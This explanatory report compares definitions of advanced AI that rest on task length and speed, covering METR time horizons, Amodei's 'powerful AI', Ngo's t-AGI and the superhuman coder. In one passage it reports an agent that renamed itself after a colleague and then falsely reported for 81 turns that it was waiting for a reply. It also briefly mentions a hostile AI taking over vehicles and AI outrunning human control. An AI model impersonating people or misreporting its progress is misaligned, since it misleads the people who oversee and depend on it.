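# Defining advanced AI by the length of task it can complete and its speed relative to humans

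## Task length, running time and speed: the quantities involved

Several AI developers and commentators define advanced AI as AI that can work alone on tasks that would take a person hours, days or weeks, and finish them many times faster. The best-known definition comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that meets conditions on skill, autonomy, speed and the number of copies running at once. OpenAI describes a nearer goal in similar terms. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

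Older discussions often used the phrase "human-level intelligence", which is hard to test for because AI systems far outdo people at some things and fall far behind them at others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says of scores on standard tests (benchmarks) that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". It proposes measuring what a model can do in human working time. A reader who has never seen the benchmark still has some idea of how much an engineer can do in a day.

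"Long" and "fast" can each refer to several quantities, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. In an invented example, a research team needs to rewrite its data-loading code, a job that takes an engineer 8 hours. Each attempt by an AI agent takes 40 minutes and 300 steps, and half of its attempts succeed.

### Agents and the tool loop

An agent is an AI model "using tools in a loop" (Hannah Moran of Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025), so it can take many steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one.

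The model only produces text, and software called the harness turns some of that text into actions. In the example, the engineer types a request and the model responds with a command, perhaps one that opens a file. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model then produces another command. Each pass through this loop is one step, so 300 steps in 40 minutes is an average of eight seconds a step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or hits a limit that the operator set.

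Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. An agent chooses its next action based on the last result, such as a failed test, and may pause to ask a person for information or a decision. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so any task-length figure for a model also depends on the harness used.

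### What makes a task long

Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task, which is 8 hours in the example. It is the same whichever machine attempts the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds the condition that the work cannot easily be divided among several people. Under that rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand copies of an agent may therefore produce a thousand hours' worth of work in an afternoon without any of them completing a task longer than an hour. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem, can count as a single long task.

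Running time is the clock time the agent spends, which is 40 minutes in this example. Many readers confuse it with task length because of METR's term "time horizon", which is the task length at which a model is likely to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, explained in a note for METR (2026) that the horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not the time it can work independently. If the agent in the example did equally well across many 8-hour tasks of the same kind, its 50% time horizon would be 8 hours, even if it never ran for longer than 40 minutes.

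An AI system can run for a long time and still fail. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image analysis tasks from biology, runs that scored close to zero took a median of 21 minutes, while runs that earned at least half marks took a median of 10. Time and score had no consistent relation within a single task, so the gap is probably because harder tasks take longer and runs on them fail more often.

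The number of steps is a third quantity, and some researchers treat it as the real measure of length. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. However, a run may take many more steps than its task requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get the location of some code from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes without achieving anything.

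The three quantities tend to rise together, but only loosely. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on tasks in ordinary computer programs. Agents used 150 steps or fewer in about a fifth of cases on tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, but always used more than 150 on tasks that take a person more than two hours. Success was less closely related to human time than the number of steps was. Of the tasks that were quick for people, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, partly because the agents had trouble reading and operating the screen.

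### What makes an AI fast

Generation speed compares how fast a model reads and writes text with how fast a person does. Suppose the model in the example writes 20 times as fast as the engineer. That alone doesn't determine how soon the job is done, because much of the 40 minutes may be spent running the team's tests. If writing takes 10 of the 40 minutes and the tests take 30, a model that writes ten times as fast as this one would still need 31 minutes.

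Task speed is task length divided by running time on a task that the agent completes. In the example, it is 480 minutes divided by 40, or 12. Task speed often depends more on how many actions the agent takes than on how fast it writes. METR attributes much of agents' speed advantage on its software tasks to their taking fewer actions, because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that, on tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people and 96.4% fewer actions, which implies that agents took roughly three times as long per action. Task speed can also fall below 1, as it did on the everyday web tasks of *ClawBench* (2026), where the median time was 266 seconds for people and 593 seconds for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

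Research pace is how fast a whole research programme advances in calendar time, compared with an earlier period. Suppose tasks like the one in the example used to take 10 days of a 50-day project. At a task speed of 12, they take less than one day. The other 40 days, when the team waits for experiments or argues over what to try next, stay the same, so the project takes about 41 days and its pace rises by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but it does not expect overall progress to keep up with those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

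Estimates of research pace are also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The same company could have both a twofold rise in research pace and a twelvefold task speed in the same month.

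Each row of the table below changes one circumstance in the example. Task speed is a ratio, so it changes whenever task length or running time changes. The other quantities can each change on their own. The last column excludes time spent on checking.

| Change | Task length | Running time | Steps | Generation speed | Task speed | Research pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 40 min | 300 | 20× | 12 | 1.2× |
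| The team times an engineer who already knows the code | 4 hours | 40 min | 300 | 20× | 6 | 1.2× |
| A slower computer runs the tests | 8 hours | 80 min | 300 | 20× | 6 | 1.2× |
| The agent sends three commands per step, and the commands take as long as before | 8 hours | 40 min | 100 | 20× | 12 | 1.2× |
| The model writes twice as fast but also twice as much | 8 hours | 40 min | 300 | 40× | 12 | 1.2× |
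| Such tasks used to fill 25 of the project's 50 days | 8 hours | 40 min | 300 | 20× | 12 | 1.8× |

Running time depends on the set-up as well as the model. The tests in *cua-speedrun* (2026) hold the tasks fixed and vary the model's reasoning effort, the harness and the number of commands per response, because each can affect running time. METR does not publish running times, saying they differ too much between set-ups and between the companies that host the models.

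### Checking and reruns

At a task speed of 12, the team gets its new code less than 12 times as fast, because somebody has to write the request and check the result, and half of the attempts fail.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the maximum speed-up as *H* / (*P* + *L* + *V*), where *H* is the time the task takes without AI, *P* is the time a worker spends specifying it, *L* is the wait for the agent and *V* is the time spent checking the result. This limit applies however good the agent is. For a task that takes 480 minutes without AI, if the worker spends 10 minutes on the request, waits 40 minutes and checks the result for 30 minutes, the maximum speed-up is 480 / 80, or 6.

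Failures reduce the speed-up further. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the engineer needs two attempts on average, each taking 40 minutes to run and 30 to check. Including the request, the total is 150 minutes, which gives a speed-up of 3.2. An engineer who skips the check and takes the first result will record a speed-up of 9.6 but hand over broken code half the time. Lijo complains that many published time savings are measured this way, leaving out the time other people later spend dealing with the errors.

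Even the speed-up of 3.2 assumes that failures are bad luck and that another attempt may succeed, but agents often fail at the same task repeatedly. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose, at the extreme, that the agent's 50% success rate means that it always completes half of such 8-hour tasks and never completes the other half. An engineer who does the job by hand after two failures then needs 355 minutes on average, a speed-up of about 1.4.

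*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) analysed an arrangement in which an expert reviews the model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the work unaided if that also fails. The tasks came from 44 occupations and took experts 7 hours on average. When OpenAI announced the study, it said the models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo notes that the paper's own figure for GPT-5 (2025) is a speed-up of between 1.12 and 1.39 times once review and repeated work are included. Newer models fail less often, but their output still takes time to review.

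### What a claim about length leaves open

The claim that a system can do 8-hour tasks can be tested only if it specifies a success rate. A 50% success rate may be enough where an automatic test catches failures and the task is easy to rerun. In a note for METR, Kwa observes that other work, where errors are serious and hard to spot, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Kwa reported in January 2026 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. At that ratio, an agent with an 8-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 5 to 12 minutes in visual computer use.

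It is less obvious which people to time. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the task, and recommends thinking of them as new hires or freelancers; someone who knows the project would often be quicker. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an 8-hour horizon could be anything from about 3.5 to 18 hours. Including the human testers' failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

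A definition also needs a rule about human help. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that the AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. METR's data cannot answer this question because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person.

The chapters that follow put these questions to each definition:

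1. Does "long" refer to human working time, running time or the number of steps?
2. How often must the system succeed?
3. Which kinds of task count?
4. Which human sets the comparison, and how well does that person already know the work?
5. What help may people give, from clarifying the request to checking the result?
6. Does "fast" refer to producing text, finishing tasks or advancing a whole research programme, and does the clock include checks and reruns?

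## Amodei's definition of powerful AI, clause by clause

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, forecasts what AI could do for health, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. The definition fixes the moment at which that period begins. Amodei expected the system to resemble the large language models of the time, though it might consist of several models working together. In outline, a powerful AI:

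1. is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch;
2. has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans;
3. can take on "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks to complete" and do them on its own, as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary";
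4. has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
5. can run as millions of copies on the computers that trained it;
6. absorbs information and generates actions at "roughly 10x-100x human speed", though slow software or the physical world may hold it back;
7. can split its copies among unrelated tasks or have them all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate".

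Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He finds the more usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage and hype", and suggests "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another substitute. Part of his concern is that people take a claim about AI less seriously when it comes with uploaded minds and space travel. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), a commentary from a legal technology organisation, found powerful AI "quite similar" to AGI. The two ideas overlap, but Amodei's list gives rough figures for speed and the number of copies, which the word "general" doesn't cover.

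### Skill and interfaces

The first condition uses a familiar standard, the skill of a Nobel Prize winner, but it is hard to test. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, three of the fields Amodei lists. The difficulty of meeting the condition also depends on which laureate the system must beat, and at what. A chemistry laureate may be an ordinary programmer, and so much easier to beat at programming than the best programmers. Amodei's examples suggest he means the harder comparison. He requires this level only in "most relevant fields" and doesn't specify how many gaps are allowed, so it is unclear whether a system that proved new theorems but wrote mediocre novels would qualify.

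In a footnote, Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves aside the debate over whether it is one ability or several, but the answer affects how to check the condition. If the abilities are separate, success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in biology, and each field needs its own test.

The interface condition is stricter than the first because it lacks the qualifier "most". The system must outdo the best humans at everything a remote worker can do, and Amodei's examples include ordering materials, directing experiments, giving people instructions and making videos. A model could excel at mathematics and still fail this condition because it clicks on the wrong part of a crowded screen. Kwa reported far shorter time horizons for visual computer use, which suggests that this was still a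 serious gap in January 2026.

### Tasks that take hours, days or weeks

The third condition does not specify whether the hours, days or weeks are human working time or the AI's running time. If they are human working time, a week-long task is about 40 hours of work. A system with a task speed of 10 to 100 would finish it in 24 minutes to 4 hours, so it could meet the condition without running overnight.

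If task length means running time, a week-long task requires the system to keep going for 168 hours. At 10 to 100 times human speed, it would complete 1,680 to 16,800 hours of human work, or between ten months and more than eight years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. This reading therefore sets a much higher standard for a fast agent than for a slow one, which could meet it by spending a week on a trivial job.

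| What the agent does | Is it a week-long task in human time? | Is it a week-long task in running time? |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes a 40-hour job in 2 hours | Yes | No |
| Takes a week over a job that takes a person an hour | No | Yes |
| Takes a week over a job that takes a person five years | Yes, and far more | Yes |
| Does an hour's work, then waits six days for cells to grow | Only if waiting counts as work | Nearly |

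Amodei and Anthropic have given conflicting hints about whether task length means human time or the system's running time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of powerful AI, Amodei measures progress in human time. A footnote cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. But Anthropic (2025), in a submission to the US government, described systems that "autonomously reason through complex tasks over extended periods", which sounds like running time. Human time is the more natural reading of the original definition, because it compares the system to an employee and because it would be odd to require a system both to be very fast and to take weeks.

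The condition also doesn't include a success rate. The 50% in Amodei's footnote is METR's convention, and an employee who failed half of their week-long assignments would not keep the job for long. The choice of rate makes a large difference over a week. Suppose the work consists of five day-long stages, all of which must succeed, and nobody repairs a failed stage. An agent that completes 90% of such stages will complete the week's work only 59% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to complete about 98% of the stages.

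The condition allows some human help, because the system may ask for clarification. It sets no limit on the number of questions, and Anthropic widened the allowance to "clarification and feedback", which could include someone reviewing unfinished work and redirecting it. Waiting for answers also greatly reduces a fast system's advantage. At a task speed of 100, a 40-hour job takes 24 minutes. If the agent stops twice and waits an hour for each answer, the job takes 2 hours 24 minutes and the task speed falls to about 17.

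It is also hard to say how much of a job counts as the task. In 2026 Amodei warned that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's whole job "are very different things", since engineers also test programs, manage cloud computers and revise products. An agent that writes code that would take a person a week has met the condition for coding, but perhaps not for software engineering.

### Ten to a hundred times human speed

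The speed figure describes systems that existed when Amodei wrote the essay. According to Amodei's footnote, they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person reading 250 words a minute takes two minutes to read a 500-word page, 60 times as long as the AI. Typing the page at 40 words a minute, without pausing to think, takes twelve and a half minutes, nearly 40 times as long as the AI. The chatbots of 2024 therefore already met the speed condition as the footnote explains it, although they could not do a week's work unsupervised. Amodei did not predict that the figure would rise. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips make them faster, and until then the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

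The condition is worded more broadly than the footnote. To "absorb information" could mean to learn from it, and *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short notice in a journal about AGI, gives real-time learning as an exception to AI's speed advantage. A model that reads the staff handbook in a minute has not necessarily learned the firm's habits, which a new employee picks up over several weeks. The "actions" it generates could include clicks and commands as well as text. On that reading, the agents in the 2025 comparison of human and AI workers described earlier failed the speed condition because they took longer than people over each action, even though they finished sooner.

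Amodei's caveat about slow software and the physical world makes the condition easier to meet. An agent that writes a program in a minute and then waits a day for the test results still counts as fast. In this report's terms, the condition specifies generation speed but not task speed or research pace. This distinction is easy to miss. Riley (2024), in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, a sceptical response to the essay, paraphrases the condition as being 10 to 100 times faster than humans at "absorbing information and completing tasks", which is a much stronger claim.

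Amodei's later wording is also loose. The January 2026 essay repeats the range of 10 to 100, but a few paragraphs later Amodei writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, that the country of geniuses could take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The first figure is above the range and the second is at the bottom of it. A 40-hour task would take four hours at a task speed of 10 and eight minutes at a task speed of 300.

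### Equipment, copies and cooperation

The fourth condition does not require robots. The system must be able to control equipment that already exists, and could "in theory" design its own. It would have little to control in a laboratory where people do most things by hand, but Amodei also expects AI to tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. In the 2026 essay, he treats the lack of a body as weak protection against a hostile system, which could take over self-driving cars, speed up research on robots, or pay people to do things.

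The fifth condition depends as much on the developer's computers as on the model. The same model would meet it in a large data centre but not in a small one. Amodei based the number of copies on the expected size of computing clusters by about 2027. The reasoning is that training a model takes so much computing power that the same machines can afterwards run a huge number of copies. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk about how quickly AI might advance, gives a toy example in which the training computers can perform 40 million forward passes a second. Each forward pass is one run of the model's network and produces a word or part of a word. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds takes roughly 33 passes a second, so 40 million would be enough for about 1.2 million copies at the speed in Amodei's footnote.

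The talk adds the caveat that an early system might have to reason through a thousand forward passes to match what a human researcher produces quickly, in which case the computers in the example would do the work of only about 1,200 such copies. A developer can also trade copies against speed, since the same hardware can run fewer copies faster or more copies slowly, up to a point. The definition requires millions of copies working at high speed on tasks that may also need long reasoning, and all three draw on the same supply of computing power.

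Cooperation is the least specific condition. Many short jobs do not add up to a long task, so large numbers of copies help with long tasks only if the copies can divide up a problem and combine the results. Amodei's standard is human collaboration, but human organisations vary widely in how well they collaborate, and none consists of a million copies of one employee, all prone to the same mistakes. Amodei suggests that some groups of copies might be specially trained for particular tasks, which would reduce this problem. Quartz, reporting on the 2026 essay, described the copies as "coordinating flawlessly", which is more than Amodei requires.

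### Why the conditions go together

Amodei's forecasts for biology depend on nearly all of the conditions in his definition. He predicts fast progress because AI would be a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and runs experiments as well as analysing data. That requires expert skill, the means to order materials, direct staff and operate equipment, and enough autonomy to pursue a project without constant supervision. Amodei also believes that hundreds of major discoveries are waiting to be made and that researchers could work on many of them in parallel. Copies of the AI would serve as those researchers. A system that lacked one of these abilities might still be very useful, but the forecast would not apply to it.

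Powerful AI therefore arrives only when the last condition is met. In 2026 Amodei argued that an uneven set of abilities "may not ultimately matter", because models were advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension". But uniform progress does not close a gap. If time horizons in software and visual computer use double at the same rate, and one starts out 40 times shorter than the other, the shorter one will reach any given level more than five doublings later.

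### Later versions and dates

Anthropic used a weaker version of the definition in its official submission on the White House's AI Action Plan in March 2025. The submission listed only four properties, covering skill, interfaces, autonomy and control of equipment. It changed "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" one. It also dropped the conditions on speed, copies and cooperation, so a single system that worked at human speed could have qualified. The submission kept the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", although it no longer required multiple copies of the system.

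In January 2026 Amodei restored the full list almost word for word. The thought experiment that follows goes further than the definition and describes 50 million geniuses, all "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he used the term without repeating the conditions. Estimates of when powerful AI might arrive have changed more than the definition has.

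| Date | Statement | Timing given for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "as early as 2026", but possibly much later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the US government | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary of the submission | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | possibly 1–2 years away, so 2027 or early 2028, but perhaps considerably later |
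| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | likely if AI keeps improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer", so mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The original date was the earliest Amodei thought possible, so it would not be proved wrong if powerful AI failed to arrive in 2026. The web summary could more easily be proved wrong, because Anthropic credited its forecast to Amodei's essay but presented the possible date as one the company expected. By December 2026, the period it named had begun. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also made Amodei's forecast sound more certain. In January 2026 he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, but Axios reported a "strong belief" that it would come within a year or two. Axios also described machines that build things "autonomously and perpetually", and "perpetually"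 removes any limit on the length of a task.

The January essay introduces its estimate with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", but it keeps the interval of one to two years rather than the date. Counted from October 2024, that interval would have ended in October 2026. The first and last statements in the table are 20 months apart, and over that time the earliest date in the range became about 18 months later, moving from the start of 2026 to the middle of 2027. The comparison is rough, because the first estimate is for when powerful AI becomes possible and the June one is for when it becomes likely. Still, the estimates give little sign that powerful AI was getting closer.

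Amodei's other remarks from the autumn of 2026 are more urgent. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026) accompanied a video interview in which, according to the video's title, he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He argued for slowing down to gain a year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability", which places those levels in the future. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". That describes progress on the skill condition, one field at a time, and a system could make a lot of that progress without meeting the other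 six conditions.

### Objections to the definition

Some critics doubt the motive for the definition more than its content. Quartz counted 12 uses of "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the 2026 essay and read the essay partly as a "positioning statement" by the head of a leading AI company. Amodei had anticipated this suspicion in 2024, when he wrote that Anthropic seldom talked about the benefits of AI partly for fear of sounding like a propagandist. A commercial interest does not make the conditions wrong, but it makes their vagueness more of a problem. Amodei names no test and no independent judge, so a company could announce that it had met the definition, or deny it, whichever suited it.

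*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, the notice in the AGI journal, suggests using the conditions as a checklist for building such a system, and counts skill, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies as "significant obstacles". It objects that Amodei leaves out robust generalisation (coping with unfamiliar situations), abstraction (forming general concepts) and world models (representing how the world works). Amodei could answer that the definition describes what a system does and deliberately leaves open how it works, even allowing for a different architecture. A system that really outdid the best scientists in most fields would have to cope with unfamiliar problems. The objection is stronger against anyone who checks the conditions with familiar tests, because a system might pass those without being able to cope with unfamiliar problems.

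Other readers thought the definition described too weak an AI. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter saw no argument for why AI progress would stop at the level of top humans rather than continue well past it. Another thought the essay assumed AI two or three times smarter than the smartest human, when it might be a hundred times smarter. The definition has no upper limit, since "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is a minimum. But the essay's forecasts are for a system not far above that minimum, so they could be too cautious if AI quickly moves well past it.

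The first commenter found a partial answer in one of the essay's footnotes, where Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI. He expects the effect to be smaller than people might imagine, because things other than intelligence, such as experiments and data, would come to limit progress. This argument is about how much extra intelligence would help science, and it is less reassuring about safety. By September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI's growing role in building its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

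## Other definitions that use task length or speed

Amodei's powerful AI has to be skilled, fast and numerous. Ten years earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated these qualities as three separate forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take. Later definitions attach numbers to some of these qualities or add task length.

### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

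*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting AI systems, quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

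The definition gives no figure for "much faster". It sets no task length either, though "all" covers any job that a person could finish. A competent accountant's mind running at 1,000 times its normal speed would get through a 40-hour week of work in under two and a half minutes, but it would only have ideas that the accountant could have had with more time. The chatbots of 2024 were fast but did not meet the definition, because there was a lot of human work they could not do at any speed.

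A mind like this would spend much of its time waiting. To the fast accountant, a one-hour meeting with ordinary colleagues would feel like six weeks. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, mentions that making the mind very small or having it live in a virtual world could partly solve this problem.

According to the same notes, adding more workers is a poor substitute for having a faster one. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra workers help when a job splits into parts that can be done in parallel, but they also have to spend time communicating. The notes conclude that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do at least as well, except perhaps where the group benefits from its members' different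 knowledge and approaches.

Human science gives some idea of how much extra workers add, but readers of the notes interpreted it differently. One calculated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Better coordination would solve the first problem for a data centre full of AI researchers, but a lack of easy discoveries would slow them down too.

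Bostrom thought the differences between the three forms of superintelligence would matter less in the long run, because any one form could eventually develop the others. Until then, each would be best at different tasks.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence specifies a speed but no task length, while the researcher Richard Ngo's definition of t-AGI specifies a task length but no speed. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, outperforms most experts who are given time *t* to do the task. This makes AGI a matter of degree, and Ngo gives examples of what each level would involve.

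| Time *t* | Tasks at which the system would have to beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images, spotting ungrammatical sentences |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring part of a photograph |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, doing therapy |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing apps, running experiments, reviewing scientific papers |
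| 1 month | Founding a start-up, supervising large projects, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | "Basically everything", since people can usually split longer projects into parts |

Ngo confirmed in the comments that the time limit applies only to the humans, and that the AI can take any amount of time. A 1-day AGI could therefore spend a month on each task. Ngo also does not consider how many copies run or how much computing power they use, because he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computers.

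A deadline also affects how good the experts' work is. An essay that an expert writes in a day will usually be better than one written in an hour. An AI might beat the one-hour essay and lose to the one-day essay, so the same assignment with different deadlines can test an AI at several levels.

The definition is hard to satisfy because it requires a system to beat experts at most tasks of a given length. Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Scientific discoveries and large software applications are both on Ngo's list of one-month tasks, but a system that can produce them is a 1-month AGI only if it also beats experts at most other month-long tasks, such as supervising projects.

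Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected in the comments that *t* leaves out what the expert learned beforehand. He gave the example of the physicist Edward Witten, whose years of earlier work let him answer in one second many string theory questions that no AI of the time could answer. Byrnes himself had once spent a month or two working out how an unusual laser sensor worked, and could then immediately list the effects of any design change. Ngo replied that the fair test is whether an AI can do the month of research, which requires a 1-month AGI, and that quizzing an AI on one expert's specialism "is overfitting".

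This reply saves the definition only if the examiner includes the learning in the task. It also doesn't answer Byrnes's other point, that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Byrnes expected AI to be able to summarize a 10,000-page book soon, but thought that a month of original research on a new sensor might always be beyond language models. Ngo agreed that month-long tasks would not all become possible at once, but expected them to become possible closer together in time than people would otherwise think. The framework is useful only to the extent that Ngo is right about this.

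Ngo extends the idea to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. This is stricter than the original definition even when *n* is 1, because the system must beat every individual, not just most experts. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

Genewein and colleagues use a similar comparison but add speed. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem, and works perhaps 10 or more times faster. With 50,000 experts, the human effort comes to 500,000 years, compared with 8 billion years in Ngo's version. However, Ngo's humans have only one year, which puts them at a disadvantage on any problem where each experiment takes months and depends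 on the one before. Genewein and colleagues also restrict their experts to the technology of 2010. Without that restriction, the experts could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by first building one.

### The superhuman coder

The superhuman coder is much narrower and has more numbers. It is a milestone in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over more and more of the work of AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it by what an AI company could do with the system:

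- using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers;
- each agent would, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer;
- the agents could handle tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

The second condition is about task speed. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the tasks must take 30 times less time, but the system need not write or "think" 30 times faster. Slow tests therefore make this condition harder to meet, which they do not do for Amodei's speed condition. If a job takes the best engineer 10 hours, the agent has 20 minutes, including the time to run any tests. A half-hour test suite would rule out a speed of 30 for that job, although the agent could make up for it on other jobs because the required speed is an average.

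For a company with 200 research engineers, the conditions imply 6,000 agents that together do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. Because the number of agents depends on the size of the staff, a company that hired another 200 engineers without buying more computers would need 12,000 agents, and a system that had qualified before the hiring might no longer do so.

The definition covers coding experiments but not coming up with ideas for them or setting priorities, so people would still decide what to work on. It also does not require "research taste", the judgement to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, though Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much of it as a typical researcher at a leading company.

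The definition does not specify a task length, and the two forecasters disagreed widely about what time horizon a system would need to meet it. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. Lifland's depended on which tasks were used and who was timed doing them. It was 10 years for tasks like METR's, timed with METR's human testers, and six months for real work timed with the best engineers under strong incentives.

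Part of the reason is that work inside an AI company is messier than a benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic start from month-long coding projects that come with clear instructions and automatic tests, and on which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. They then list what would still be missing:

- working in programs of more than 500,000 lines;
- managing with a vague description and no ready-made tests;
- handling several connected projects at once;
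- knowing the specialised methods of a particular company;
- being fast and cheap enough.

*Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a response from the forecasting group FutureSearch, argues that an AI could complete realistic 8-hour coding tasks in a controlled setting and still be very far from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch's central forecast for a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

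### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

OpenAI's goals also concern AI research, but they are stated as job titles instead of ratios. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced them in an October 2025 post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that the company might "totally fail at this goal".

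On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, which was a system that does "well-defined" research tasks when people direct it, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

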